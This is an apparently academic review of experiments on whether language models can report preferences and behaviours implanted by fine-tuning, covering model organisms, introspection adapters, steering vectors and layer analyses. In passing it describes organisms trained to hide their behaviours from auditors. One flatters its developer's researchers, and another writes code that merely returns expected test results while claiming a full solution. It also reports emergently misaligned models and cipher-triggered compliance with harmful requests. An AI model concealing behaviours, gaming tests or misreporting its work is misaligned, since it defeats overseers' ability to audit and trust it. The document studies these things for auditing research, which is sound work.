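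Some researchers disputed that the audit had found broken models. In one organism, the share of answers with properly formatted reasoning had fallen from 100% to 56%. A developer of AuditBench replied that the team had trained its Qwen models without reasoning, using a new chat template (the fixed layout that separates the user's turns from the model's), and that this probably explained the failure. The team's main results came from Llama models, not Qwen. Another researcher argued that most of the organisms were still roughly as good at being assistants as before, and that the problem was only that their quirks were more salient than they should be for testing auditing methods.

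The second objection accepts that the quirks are salient, which is the point that matters most here. The loss of coherence is a separate problem for self-report experiments, because the less consistent a model's choices are, the less there is for a report to describe correctly. If implanting a preference also disturbs the native ones, researchers should test native preferences in the original model.

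### Training organisms that stay close to the original model

Wang and colleagues propose checking every organism on five measures. They measure how often it shows the target behaviour (and whether the behaviour stops when its trigger is absent), how much general knowledge it retains, and how well it chats. They also test whether a judge can tell its written reasoning on maths problems from the original model's, and what share of the tokens decoded from its activations reveal the implant. All eleven earlier projects in their review had measured the target behaviour, but only one had fully reported the last measure, which is the closest to salience, and none had fully reported chat quality.

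Their results on Pando show why chat quality matters for self-report. The released organisms had learned to answer with a bare yes or no, and when the researchers asked one to explain a decision, it gave no reason. Training on bare answers can thus make an implant harder to report, whereas salience should make it easier. The models in the standard experiment also trained on bare answers but could still report their weights when asked. They had trained on far fewer examples (5,000, against Pando's 100,000) and were more capable before that training.

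To compare ways of training, Wang and colleagues made organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions. The organisms favoured a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. The researchers trained some with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the biased answers and others with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. They also tried mixing in general chat data and merging the trained model with the original. The table gives the results for the age bias, on a scale where 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from the original model.

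| Recipe | Medical accuracy | Natural reasoning | Natural activations | Average of all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | .74 | .95 | 1.00 | .92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with chat data | .71 | .80 | 1.00 | .86 |
| DPO | .88 | .97 | .99 | .96 |
| DPO with chat data | .94 | .88 | 1.00 | .96 |
| DPO with merging | .92 | .96 | .99 | .97 |

The last column also includes general knowledge and chat quality, and every row covers only organisms that had properly learned the bias. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning for all three biases, mainly because it preserved more of the model's medical knowledge. The researchers suspected that it did so because DPO penalises moving too far from the original model, but adding such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning barely changed the scores.

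Mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The model organisms picked up the style of the added data. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of their reasoning traces on maths problems contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so, which they say departs from the advice of Minder and colleagues.

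However, the two groups tested different things. Minder and colleagues added web text to documents that had left a strong trace, whereas the medical organisms had almost no trace to remove. Web text can also reduce chat quality, which was about 37% below the original model's in the few Pando organisms trained on it, compared with 10% to 20% below in those trained without it. It makes sense to measure the trace first and mix in other data only if there is a trace to remove, which may be rare for implants based on choices.

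Merging is simpler, because it happens after training. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the merged model has the weights

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

with q between 0 and 1. For a LoRA adapter this just means multiplying the constant α by q, so that the model adds a weaker version of the same change. In one organism with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as in the unmerged model, while at 0.6 it had fallen below the researchers' threshold. As q decreased, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's. The other two biases barely weakened down to q = 0.6.

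### When a more natural organism is easier to read

The results of Wang and colleagues complicate the assumption that an implant is easier to detect the more fine-tuning distorts the model. If that assumption held, a self-report experiment on a distorted model would always be too easy.

The study examined 19 model organisms built on a small OLMo model, each with one of three harmless quirks. The logit lens revealed the quirks better in organisms that were closer to the original model. Its success correlated with general knowledge (rank correlation .76), chat quality (.61) and the naturalness of the reasoning (.58).

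They found something similar when they retrained 80 of the Pando organisms with DPO, keeping the hidden rules the same. The logit lens became more useful for recovering the rule mainly in organisms whose knowledge and chat quality had improved. Together, changes in the four measures other than target behaviour explained 25% of the variation in how much more useful the logit lens became, beyond what rule complexity explained. But only one of the eight other methods they tried showed a significant relationship, and that one was less robust.

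The medical organisms show no general pattern. For these, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a related tool that estimates how an intermediate activation affects the final output. It revealed more about the race bias in organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of .49), but less about the gender bias in organisms with better chat quality (−.40). These results are all correlations, so they don't establish that damage to a model hides its implant.

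These results are also compatible with the findings of Minder and colleagues, because the two groups measure different kinds of readability. Minder and colleagues measure a trace that is present even when the model processes unrelated text, while with Pando, the logit lens reads the activations as the model is deciding about a car. A preference can be undetectable when the model processes a football report but still be clearly represented when it makes a relevant decision.

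Self-report probably depends more on what the model represents during the relevant task than on what it represents in unrelated text, because researchers show Macbeth two condos when they ask him about condos. A native preference may be just as active when a question concerns it, so low salience in unrelated text doesn't show that native preferences are harder to report.

### From outside readings to the model's own reports

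The evidence shows that outside tools can read some implants easily, but we are only inferring that the model can also read them and uses what it reads to describe itself.

One reason for doubt is that the tools use information the model lacks. Computing an activation difference requires both the original and the fine-tuned model, but the fine-tuned model has only its own activations. When Minder and colleagues decoded those activations without subtracting the original model's, they found far fewer relevant tokens. The trace does influence the fine-tuned model's output, since removing it made the model worse at predicting the training documents, but the model may still be unable to report what the trace is about.

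The medical organisms allow a partial test because researchers can check whether the bias appears in their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained them only on which answer to choose, so any reasoning they wrote came from abilities they already had. When an organism gave the biased answer, its reasoning explicitly relied on the patient's race 79% of the time for the race bias, on gender 44% of the time for the gender bias, and on age 9% of the time for the age bias. All three kinds of organism had almost no readable trace in unrelated text, so salience of that sort can't explain why the rates differ so much.

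The correlation between how natural the activations were and how often the reasoning mentioned the bias was −.28 for the race bias, .21 for the gender bias and −.21 for the age bias. None of these remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The organisms hardly varied in salience, so these results aren't strong evidence that it makes no difference. Writing that a patient's ethnicity may affect the dose is also different from reporting a general tendency to give Asian patients less medicine.

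A better test would remove the trace. Researchers could implant random weights in an open model, measure its choices and reports, then reset the activations along δ̄, as Minder and colleagues did, and measure both again. If the reports became less accurate while the choices stayed the same, the reports depended at least partly on the trace. If neither changed, the model didn't need the trace to report. Strengthening the trace would be less informative because of causal bypassing: a stronger signal about condos might just make the model talk about condos.

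Researchers could also train several organisms with the same preferences but different salience, by varying the amount of unrelated data or the value of q. They would have to compare organisms whose choices still match, because both methods can weaken the preference along with the trace. If the reports are equally accurate at every level of salience, salience is no reason to discount a positive result. If accuracy falls as the trace fades, the accuracy with no trace left is the better guide to how accurately models report native preferences, at least for those that leave no trace in unrelated text.

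## Checking how recency and length of training affect self-report

An implanted preference is usually the last thing the model learned. An earlier version of the model lacks it, so comparing the two versions would reveal it. The model has also trained on it only briefly, perhaps for a few thousand updates, whereas ordinary training had far longer to shape the native preferences.

A fine-tuned preference is usually the last thing a model learned, trained only briefly, and missing from the original model, but experimenters can separate these properties. If they then train the model on something else, the preference is no longer the last thing it learned, but it is still missing from the original model. If they instead make the fine-tuning ten times longer, the model still learns the preference last, but the training is no longer brief.

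The three also lead to different predictions. If whatever a model learned last is especially accessible, implants should be easier to report than native preferences. They should also be easier to report if a model describes itself by detecting differences from a reference version, because its native preferences are part of that version. But if a model learns to act on a preference before it learns to describe it, brief training would make implants harder to report.

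### Whether a model can tell what it learned last

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model's activations show when it learned something. They wrote questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string, so that the model couldn't use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another. They then asked about each person in a form the model hadn't trained on and recorded its activations.

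When the researchers averaged the activations for each group, the six averages lay along a single direction in the order of training. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read activations, to tell the first group from the last. The probes were over 90% accurate, even for people they hadn't trained on. When the researchers trained the model on an early group again, that group moved to the most recent end. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probes were still right about 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

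A preference implanted at the end of training may therefore carry a marker of being new. The marker could help a model answer an open question, such as whether it has any unusual tendencies, but reporting Macbeth's taste in condos requires preference weights, which the marker doesn't contain.

It is also unclear whether a model can use the marker without practice. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model to say which of two training stages a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the names they had left out of this fine-tuning. They leave open whether a model could do this without the fine-tuning, and the first reports in the standard experiment come from models with no training in reporting.

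The marker also depends on the amount of training. Training on a group for fifteen passes instead of five moved the marker further towards the recent end. If many stages of training reinforced a native preference, the marker might therefore not place it at the old end. The experiments can't settle this because they covered facts about people, not preferences, and only training that the researchers did themselves.

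### What later training does to behaviour and reports

A more direct test is to implant a preference, train the model on something else, and then measure both its choices and its reports. If the reports become less accurate while the choices stay the same, the preference was easier to report before because it was the last thing the model had learned.

Later training can remove behaviour learned in fine-tuning. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied versions of Qwen3-32B trained to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make them less self-interested. They found that further fine-tuning on harmless data could erase this behaviour while leaving the model's general capabilities intact. The behaviour lasted better if the original training had also included the model's own answers to ordinary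 questions, or if the model had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy.

De la Fuente and Conmy measured only behaviour, so their results don't show whether self-descriptions fade at the same rate. The results do point to a difference between native preferences and implants, which is that any native preference still present in a finished model has lasted through all the training that came after it, while a fresh implant hasn't yet been through any later training.

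In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) measured both how models behaved and how they described themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. This made the models give harmful answers on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then realigned the models by training them on the same questions with correct answers. In a parallel experiment, they used 6,000 examples of insecure code, followed by secure code.

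At each stage they scored the models' answers to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models whether they were harmless or harmful. The models gave these self-reports in several formats, such as a number or a reply to an unrelated question in one of two languages that stood for the two traits. Both measures in the table run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Before any fine-tuning, all three models scored below 0.1 on both.

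| Model and training data | Behaviour when misaligned | Behaviour when realigned | Self-rating when misaligned | Self-rating when realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, trivia | .80 | .18 | .64 | .00 |
| Mini, trivia | .60 | .52 | .59 | .26 |
| Nano, trivia | .73 | .60 | .63 | .17 |
| Full model, code | .41 | .17 | .59 | .08 |
| Mini, code | .56 | .32 | .24 | .31 |
| Nano, code | .21 | .23 | .27 | .31 |

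In the full model, realignment reduced both the behaviour and the self-rating. In the two smaller trivia models, the self-rating fell much further than the behaviour, so the realigned nano model still gave harmful answers while rating itself as nearly harmless. One would expect this if being learned last makes a tendency easier to report. But in the mini code model, the behaviour improved while the self-rating got slightly worse.

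The way the researchers scored behaviour may explain part of the gap. They generated ten answers to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer half the time before realignment and a tenth of the time afterwards. After realignment, 65% of prompts will still produce at least one harmful answer in ten, so the model's score stays high even though "harmless" has become a fair description of its typical answer.

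Realignment also trained the models on the opposite of what they had learned, rather than on something unrelated, so it may have taught them a new self-description directly. That would be another case of causal bypassing. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for the misaligned models. Their results show that later training can change behaviour and self-description by different amounts, but not that a tendency gets harder to report just because other training followed it.

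### How introspection adapters work

An *introspection adapter* is a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned versions of a model describe what they learned in fine-tuning. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues fine-tune many versions of a model M, usually Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has its own behaviour adapter Δᵢ and a known behaviour. For example, one version downplays fire risks, and another brings up tidal pools whatever the topic.

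For each version, the researchers pair general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics, with correct first-person answers. They then train a single introspection adapter A across all the versions by minimising

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)]

where x is a question, y is the correct answer for version i, ⊕ means adding an adapter, and E is the average over versions and questions. Training changes only A. Since similar questions have different correct answers for different versions, A can't succeed by learning one stock answer. It has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ.

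Adapters trained in this way tend to report behaviours that the model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues therefore add a second training stage that uses DPO. They hold out a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage and have the adapter describe models with those behaviours. A language model then scores each description from 1 to 10. The preferred description in a pair must score at least 7, and the rejected one at least two points lower. Other pairs contrast the correct description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. This stage made reports more accurate for new behaviours of familiar kinds and for models unlike those in training.

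The main test was AuditBench, whose 56 models have also been trained not to admit their hidden behaviours. An automated investigator used the introspection adapter alongside ordinary conversation and made ten guesses about each model. At least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. The lead is modest and ten guesses is generous, but the adapter had never been trained on models like these.

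It also did fairly well on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. It identified the missing refusals at least once in seven of them, though it never mentioned the cipher.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out an ability the model already has. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer performed 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter across all layers, so a very small change is enough to produce many correct reports. They don't claim that the reports are introspective in the sense of Binder and colleagues.

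Every behaviour in the adapter's training is a difference from M. The adapter could therefore succeed by learning to describe what Δᵢ adds to M's usual activations. Minder and colleagues decoded a similar difference from outside the model. M's native preferences are present with or without Δᵢ, so an adapter that described only the difference would not report them.

### Reporting behaviours that the model already had

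Shenoy and colleagues tested this for two hidden behaviours, each time using an AuditBench model, M′, as the starting model. One M′ gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with other people. When the other was given unsolvable programming problems, it wrote code that just returned the expected test results and presented it as a complete solution.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of M′ with further behaviours, either harmful role-play or behaviours that appear only after a trigger. They trained an adapter, without the DPO stage, to report these added behaviours but never the hidden one. Then they applied the adapter to M′ itself, which reported the two hidden behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses. The figures were 22% and 26% when the model learned the same behaviours after the adapter was trained. Without an adapter, the models never reported either behaviour.

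This is the closest available test of recency because it changes what counts as new without changing the behaviour. In both conditions, the hidden behaviour was the last one the tested model had learned, but in only one had the adapter trained on models that already had it. Newness relative to the starting model clearly helped, since the rate fell by more than half without it. But the adapter must also have learned something more general than how to describe differences from the starting model, or the rate would have dropped to zero.

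The drop may exaggerate how hard older behaviours are to report. Every version of M′ used to train the adapter had the hidden behaviour, and the correct answers never mentioned it, so the training rewarded the adapter for leaving it out. Any adapter trained this way would have the same problem with native preferences. A model asked about itself without an adapter has had no such training, so the drop doesn't show that older preferences are harder for it to report.

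In a separate experiment with Qwen3-14B, adapters also named AuditBench behaviours more often when their training covered more categories of behaviour, rising from 1.9% of the time with one category to 10.0% with five. The drop from 22% and 26% therefore measures the effect of newness only if both adapters were trained on the same categories.

The 0% baseline is also a little too easy to beat, because it comes from models without an adapter. Models with an adapter often report behaviours they don't have, so a stricter baseline would be how often they report these two behaviours when they have neither.

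The most serious limit, however, is that an experimenter gave M′ its "pre-existing" behaviour through narrow fine-tuning on examples of it. The behaviour may therefore be as conspicuous and as confined in the weights as any other implant, and it is pre-existing only in the sense that it came before the adapter's training. With just two such behaviours, the experiment is some evidence that reports don't depend entirely on newness, but it doesn't show how often an adapter would report a leaning towards caution that the model learned in ordinary training.

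### Reporting changes that nobody intended

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied less artificial behaviours in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B that other people had shared on Hugging Face, a public site for models. Most of these people had trained the models for their own purposes, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals as a side effect.

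The researchers used 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories to measure whether each version had become safer or riskier than the original, then asked that version how it had changed. Without an introspection adapter, the models were right about the direction of the change in 13% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the test, compared with 33% for random guessing.

The table shows how an adapter like that of Shenoy and colleagues did on versions it hadn't trained on. It also shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the training data.

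| Test | Introspection adapter | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar categories | 72% | 65% |
| Gemma, familiar categories | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen, new categories | 47% | 48% |
| Gemma, new categories | 44% | 51% |

These are weak results for changes that were still recent in all three senses. The implanted behaviours in earlier tests may have been easier to report because researchers had made them distinct and given each a clear description. A slight weakening of refusals is harder to notice. But the failure of the models without an adapter is weak evidence about whether they know their present tendencies, because they had to describe a change without access to the original model. Vaugrante and colleagues asked only what the model was like now, and the changes they had made were much larger.

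Yoshida and colleagues then built an adapter that receives two separate inputs at each layer, the output of the original weights and what fine-tuning adds to it. Its accuracy in new categories was 56% for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. To check whether keeping the inputs separate mattered, they gave a variant only the sum of the two. On a five-way test that also covered the size of the change, Qwen's score fell from 32.5 to 17.5, about chance level.

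This design seems to work better because it separates what fine-tuning added from what was already there. It loses that advantage for native preferences in the original model, because fine-tuning has added nothing and the second input is zero. A better score on this task is therefore evidence that the design improves reports of changes, but not reports of the preferences a model started with.

### How reports lag behind choices

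The remaining sense of recency is length of training, which may make implants harder to report. Atkinson and colleagues tracked the choices and reports of five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as the models learned the preferences of the 100 characters. Each update used 32 choices, and the models went through the data only once.

To find the used weights, the researchers fitted a regression to 16 choices per character. They used the probability the model gave each option, which holds more information than a bare "A" or "B". They compared these weights with the average of 24 reports. The main run, on the 32-billion-parameter model, produced these correlations:

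| Updates | Used against target weights | Reported against used weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

After 1,000 updates, the model had seen about 320 choices for each character and already followed the characters' preferences well, but its reports were poor. After 3,000 updates, its choices were slightly better and its reports were much better, although it had never trained on a report. An experimenter who stopped once the choices looked good would have concluded that this model can hardly describe its preferences.

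The run is not typical, however, because Atkinson and colleagues selected it partly for accurate reports. They tried 15 combinations of training settings and kept the one with the best average of choice and report scores after 2,000 updates. With their default settings, models of all five sizes learned to choose well, with correlations of about .9, but only the largest began to regain the moderate accuracy its reports had before training.

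The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with clearly negative scores, meaning that they tended to report the preferences the wrong way round. For example, a model might say that a character likes quiet washing machines but pick noisy ones for him. This is odder than a score of zero, which is roughly what a model would get if it ignored the implant and reported common sense. The implant seems to have pushed these reports in the wrong direction, and Atkinson and colleagues have only a speculative explanation, involving the layers that store the preference.

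The lag doesn't occur in every model either. When Atkinson and colleagues trained two Gemma-4 models with 15 combinations of settings, the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor. Only runs with the larger, 31-billion-parameter model combined very good choices with accurate reports. In the other runs with very good choices, the correlation between reported and used weights was .3 or less. So for Gemma, longer training doesn't explain why some reports are accurate and others aren't.

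Even in Qwen3-32B, the early reports may understate the model's ability to self-report accurately, because the early collapse in accuracy didn't appear when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason in writing before answering. The model may already have contained the information at that stage but been unable to use it in a direct answer. But written reasoning also lets the model make trial choices first, which the standard experiment rules out.

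### Whether each preference needs time to settle

One explanation for the lag is that each preference needs long training before the model can report it. Another is that the model has to learn something more general, after which it can report new preferences quickly. Atkinson and colleagues have a result that favours the second explanation, although they obtained it for a different purpose.

They took two versions of the model, one after 1,000 updates and one from the later stage when its reports were accurate. They trained small adapters on each version for characters that neither had seen, using the same data for both and only 24 updates per character. They kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both models chose well. In every pair, the correlation between reported and used weights was below .3 on the earlier model and above .9 on the later one.

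The researchers selected the pairs for this contrast, so the result doesn't show how often the contrast occurs. It does show that a model can accurately report a preference it learned in 24 updates. These preferences were as recent and had as much training as the ones the earlier model failed to report. The difference was the model's previous training on other characters. The layer experiments suggest that this previous training changed where the model stores preferences of this kind.

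If so, native preferences wouldn't be easier to report than implanted ones just because they had much longer training. That training would also have to put them in a form the model can use when it reports its preferences, and nothing in ordinary training obviously requires this.

### Why the score before training may mislead

Before preference training, most of the Qwen3 models described their choices better than chance, but at first they couldn't describe the new preferences the training gave them. Settled preferences therefore seem easier to report than new ones.

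But common sense, which Atkinson and colleagues suspect is behind the early scores, could produce the same pattern. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model picks a quiet, cheap washing machine for Gregor Samsa, and its self-report lists quiet and a low price as important to him. Fine-tuning then teaches it that Samsa likes noisy, expensive machines. If its choices change and its report doesn't, the correlation collapses, even though the model is no worse at describing itself than before. Its report was always a guess about what people like, and that guess no longer matches its choices.

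The later rise from .25 to .83 is more informative than the early scores, because a model can't use common sense to guess random weights. It shows that at least one model could act on new preferences well before it could report them directly. A poor report of a briefly trained implanted preference is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report its native preferences. An experimenter who gets one should continue the training and retest before drawing a conclusion. Short training doesn't weaken the evidence from a good report, though the report may be good partly because the implanted preference was the last one learned.

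## Checking where in the weights the preference is stored

A preference added by fine-tuning is usually stored in a small adapter, while one learned in ordinary training may not be stored in any particular place. If models can only describe preferences that are compact or stored in certain layers, a model that accurately describes a fine-tuned preference may be unable to describe the values it learned in ordinary training.

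An adapter's size doesn't determine which layers it changes. A tiny adapter can cover every layer while a large one is confined to a single layer, and the two can affect self-report differently.

### How simple an implant can be

When a model fine-tuned on risky choices calls itself risk-seeking, the change inside it can be very simple. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained a rank-64 adapter on such choices in one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They recorded the vector it added to the activations at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a description of the battle of Trafalgar. The adapter could have used 64 independent directions, but nearly all the vectors lay along a single line. It acted much like a steering vector, adding the same direction whatever the text was about.

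They also trained steering vectors directly, without an adapter. These did as well as the adapters or better on every task but one. In that task, the model learned to take risks only after a trigger, and neither method got it to report the trigger accurately.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, tried an even smaller change, a rank-1 adapter on one layer. They used three behaviours from Betley and colleagues' study: taking risks, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word. The table shows the share of answers in which the model described its behaviour correctly. For the third column, the researchers extracted the main direction that an adapter had added, and for the last column, they trained a steering vector directly.

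| Behaviour | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | Extracted direction | Trained steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | .85 | .82 | .76 | .87 |
| Secret word "ring" | .66 | .72 | .64 | .66 |
| Secret word "spring" | .56 | .68 | .53 | .61 |

The rank-1 results come from whichever layer worked best for each behaviour, so they show what is possible, not what a typical layer would give. (The paper gives the rank of the larger adapter as 32 in one place and 64 in another.)

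The questions were also easy to answer without self-knowledge. In one, the model had to say in a single word whether it preferred risk or safety. A vector that only made the word "risk" more likely would produce the right answer, which would again be causal bypassing. The scores show that one direction is enough for an accurate report, but not that the report is grounded.

In the standard experiment, the model has to learn much more: 500 random weights for 100 characters. A vector that is the same for every prompt is unlikely to store them all, but the vector can depend on the name in the prompt. In another task, Wang, Engels and colleagues gave cities code names, trained the model on their distances from other places, and added a vector only at the code name's tokens. With that vector, the model could often identify the city. A vector at the tokens of "Macbeth" might store his five preference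 weights in a similar way.

Atkinson and colleagues have some evidence that a small change is enough to teach a model one character. They trained rank-2 adapters on a single new character for 24 updates. However, the adapters covered every layer and relied on what the model had already learned from 100 other characters.

### Whether a model notices that something was added

If fine-tuning instills a preference by adding a direction to the model's activations, the model might report that preference by detecting that its activations differ from normal. Values learned in ordinary training produce no such difference, so accurate reports of fine-tuned preferences would then be weak evidence that the model can report those values, however many controls the experiment had.

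Models can sometimes detect a direction added to their activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by injecting vectors for 50 random words. He made each vector by taking Claude's activations when it was asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. None of the released Claude models reported detecting an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection.

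The model was more sensitive to some disturbances than to others. It detected no random vectors until Lindsey made them about as large as a word vector at four times the usual strength, and even then it detected only 9 out of 100.

The model also had to be told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. The prompts in the standard experiment are about condos and don't mention any change to the model. If the model has to be told about a change before it can notice one, noticing the change is a poor explanation for its self-reports in that experiment.

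Researchers disagree about what injection experiments measure. According to *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), Singh and colleagues argue that the results fit generic anomaly detection, and another group found that simple yes-or-no tests partly measure a general shift towards "yes". Lindsey had checked for this shift by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions normally answered "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise found that a simple link between certain vectors and "yes" answers couldn't explain detection in open models.

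*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* counts anomaly detection as a form of introspection, as long as the report depends internally on the change and doesn't just translate it into words. That definition may be reasonable, but meeting it doesn't show that the results carry over to values learned in ordinary training. An anomaly detector could meet it and still miss a model's learned leaning towards caution, because caution is normal for that model.

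However, describing a preference takes more than detecting an anomaly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that identifying an injected concept relied on later layers than detecting it did, and on largely different mechanisms. A model that detected only that something about Macbeth was unusual couldn't report that he wants a large condo with low ceilings.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) also reports that training can teach much smaller models to detect steering reliably. A researcher who trains a model to report implanted preferences should therefore check whether it has only learned to detect that it has been changed.

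### Whether the added direction was already there

Wang, Engels and colleagues have a different explanation for why steering vectors lead to self-reports. They suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk and uses these representations in many tasks. Fine-tuning finds a direction that activates one of these representations, which then influences both the model's choices and its description of itself.

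This would make the results more likely to carry over to values learned in ordinary training. If a tendency towards caution learned there used the same representation of risk, the model could report it in the same way, without detecting anything new.

Some of their results support this. When they decoded the direction from a model trained to make safe choices, the top tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. But the directions for other tasks had no readable meaning. Vectors trained for the same task from different random starting points also had low cosine similarity, meaning they pointed in quite different directions. So the model doesn't have a single direction for each concept, one that training always finds.

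That also weakens Bozoukov and colleagues' argument that self-awareness is specific to each domain. They compared the vectors for risky choices and insecure code in the same base model and found cosine similarities between −.27 and .19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But if two vectors for the same task can be nearly unrelated, unrelated vectors for different tasks don't show that the model uses different mechanisms.

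When each vector was also tried on the other task, the model described the other behaviour in only 10% to 22% of answers. This is better evidence that the vectors contain different things, but we wouldn't expect a vector for risk to make a model call its code insecure. The model could still have a single mechanism that describes whatever tendency is active.

Researchers could help decide between the two explanations by leaving the steering vector in place while training the rest of the model on other text, so that the network adapts to the vector. If the model had been reporting the vector because it was unusual, its reports should get worse even if its choices stayed the same, but if it was using an existing representation of risk, its reports and choices should both last.

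### Why the layer matters

The clearest evidence that location affects self-report comes from Atkinson and colleagues. They compared two stages of the same Qwen3-32B training run, an early one when the model chose well but reported poorly, and a later one when it did both well. At each stage they removed the adapter from one layer after another, starting from either end of the network, and measured how far the choices and reports moved from the target weights.

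Removing layers had its effect five or six layers closer to the input in the later model than in the early model, out of 64 layers. The preferences seem to have moved towards the input during training. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if the preference is available before the layers that produce the words. They found the same early location in a Gemma-4 model with accurate reports.

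This comparison alone can't show that the move caused the improvement, since the later model had also received more training. So they controlled the location directly in Qwen3-14B, which reported its preferences poorly when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate, and the model's choices still correlated with the target weights at .75 or higher.

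The improvement might have come simply from training fewer parameters, so the researchers also tried training only the later layers. With the first 5, 10 or 15 layers frozen, the models tended to report their preferences the wrong way round. With 20 or more frozen, the reports were unrelated to the models' choices. A smaller adapter therefore helped only when it was in the early layers.

Two other studies fit this pattern. Wang, Engels and colleagues taught models numerical functions from examples. Models trained with an adapter on one early layer could describe the functions, but models with adapters on every layer almost never could. Shenoy and colleagues put introspection adapters on single layers of Qwen3-14B, and these worked best in the early to middle layers and worse after the midpoint. These adapters change how the model reports, rather than what it prefers, but they too seem to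 depend partly on processing in later layers.

A preference that fine-tuning stores in few weights isn't necessarily easy for the model to report, because training all layers with default settings can put the preference too late in the network for the model to describe it. A preference learned in ordinary training might be easier to report if it sits earlier, even if it involves many more weights. These experiments don't show where a leaning towards caution would sit.

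### Whether choices and reports use the same parts of the model

A preference stored in the right part of the weights should contribute to both the model's choices and its reports. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output. They gradually scaled each of the small single-character adapters from zero to full strength and used gradients to estimate how much each part of the adapter changed the model's answer. They did this separately for choices and reports, then computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores.

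The similarity averaged .34 in models with accurate reports, where reports and choices both relied most on layer 38. It averaged .08 in models with inaccurate reports, where reports also relied most on layer 38 but choices relied most on layer 49. In these models, the preference therefore mainly affected choices after the layer that mattered most for reports.

These scores are only estimates, so the researchers also switched off parts of the adapters. They kept only the weight matrices that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect.

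This is evidence that some accurate reports are grounded, because changing the parts behind the choices also affects the reports. But the scores of the accurate and inaccurate models overlap, with standard deviations of .26 and .10 respectively. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, about one accurate model in six scores below the average inaccurate model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a correct confabulator, and say that their method can't reliably classify individual models.

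The researchers built every accurate model on the later stage of training and every inaccurate one on the early stage, so something else about the later stage could have raised the similarity. They partly addressed this by comparing the 100 characters within the early model, which reported some characters' preferences better than others'. Similarity was higher for characters with more accurate reports, but the correlation was only .197, so similarity explained about 4% of the variance in accuracy, and the correlation's confidence interval nearly included zero.

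This method would also be difficult to use on a native preference. It works by turning an adapter up from zero, and a native preference has no adapter, so researchers would have to change the model's activations instead.

### What a high-rank change can do

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a case where a low-rank change wasn't enough. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and trained it to say how its answer would change without the hint. They derived the correct explanations from the original model's answers with and without the hint. During training, they also penalised the model for changing how it answered the questions.

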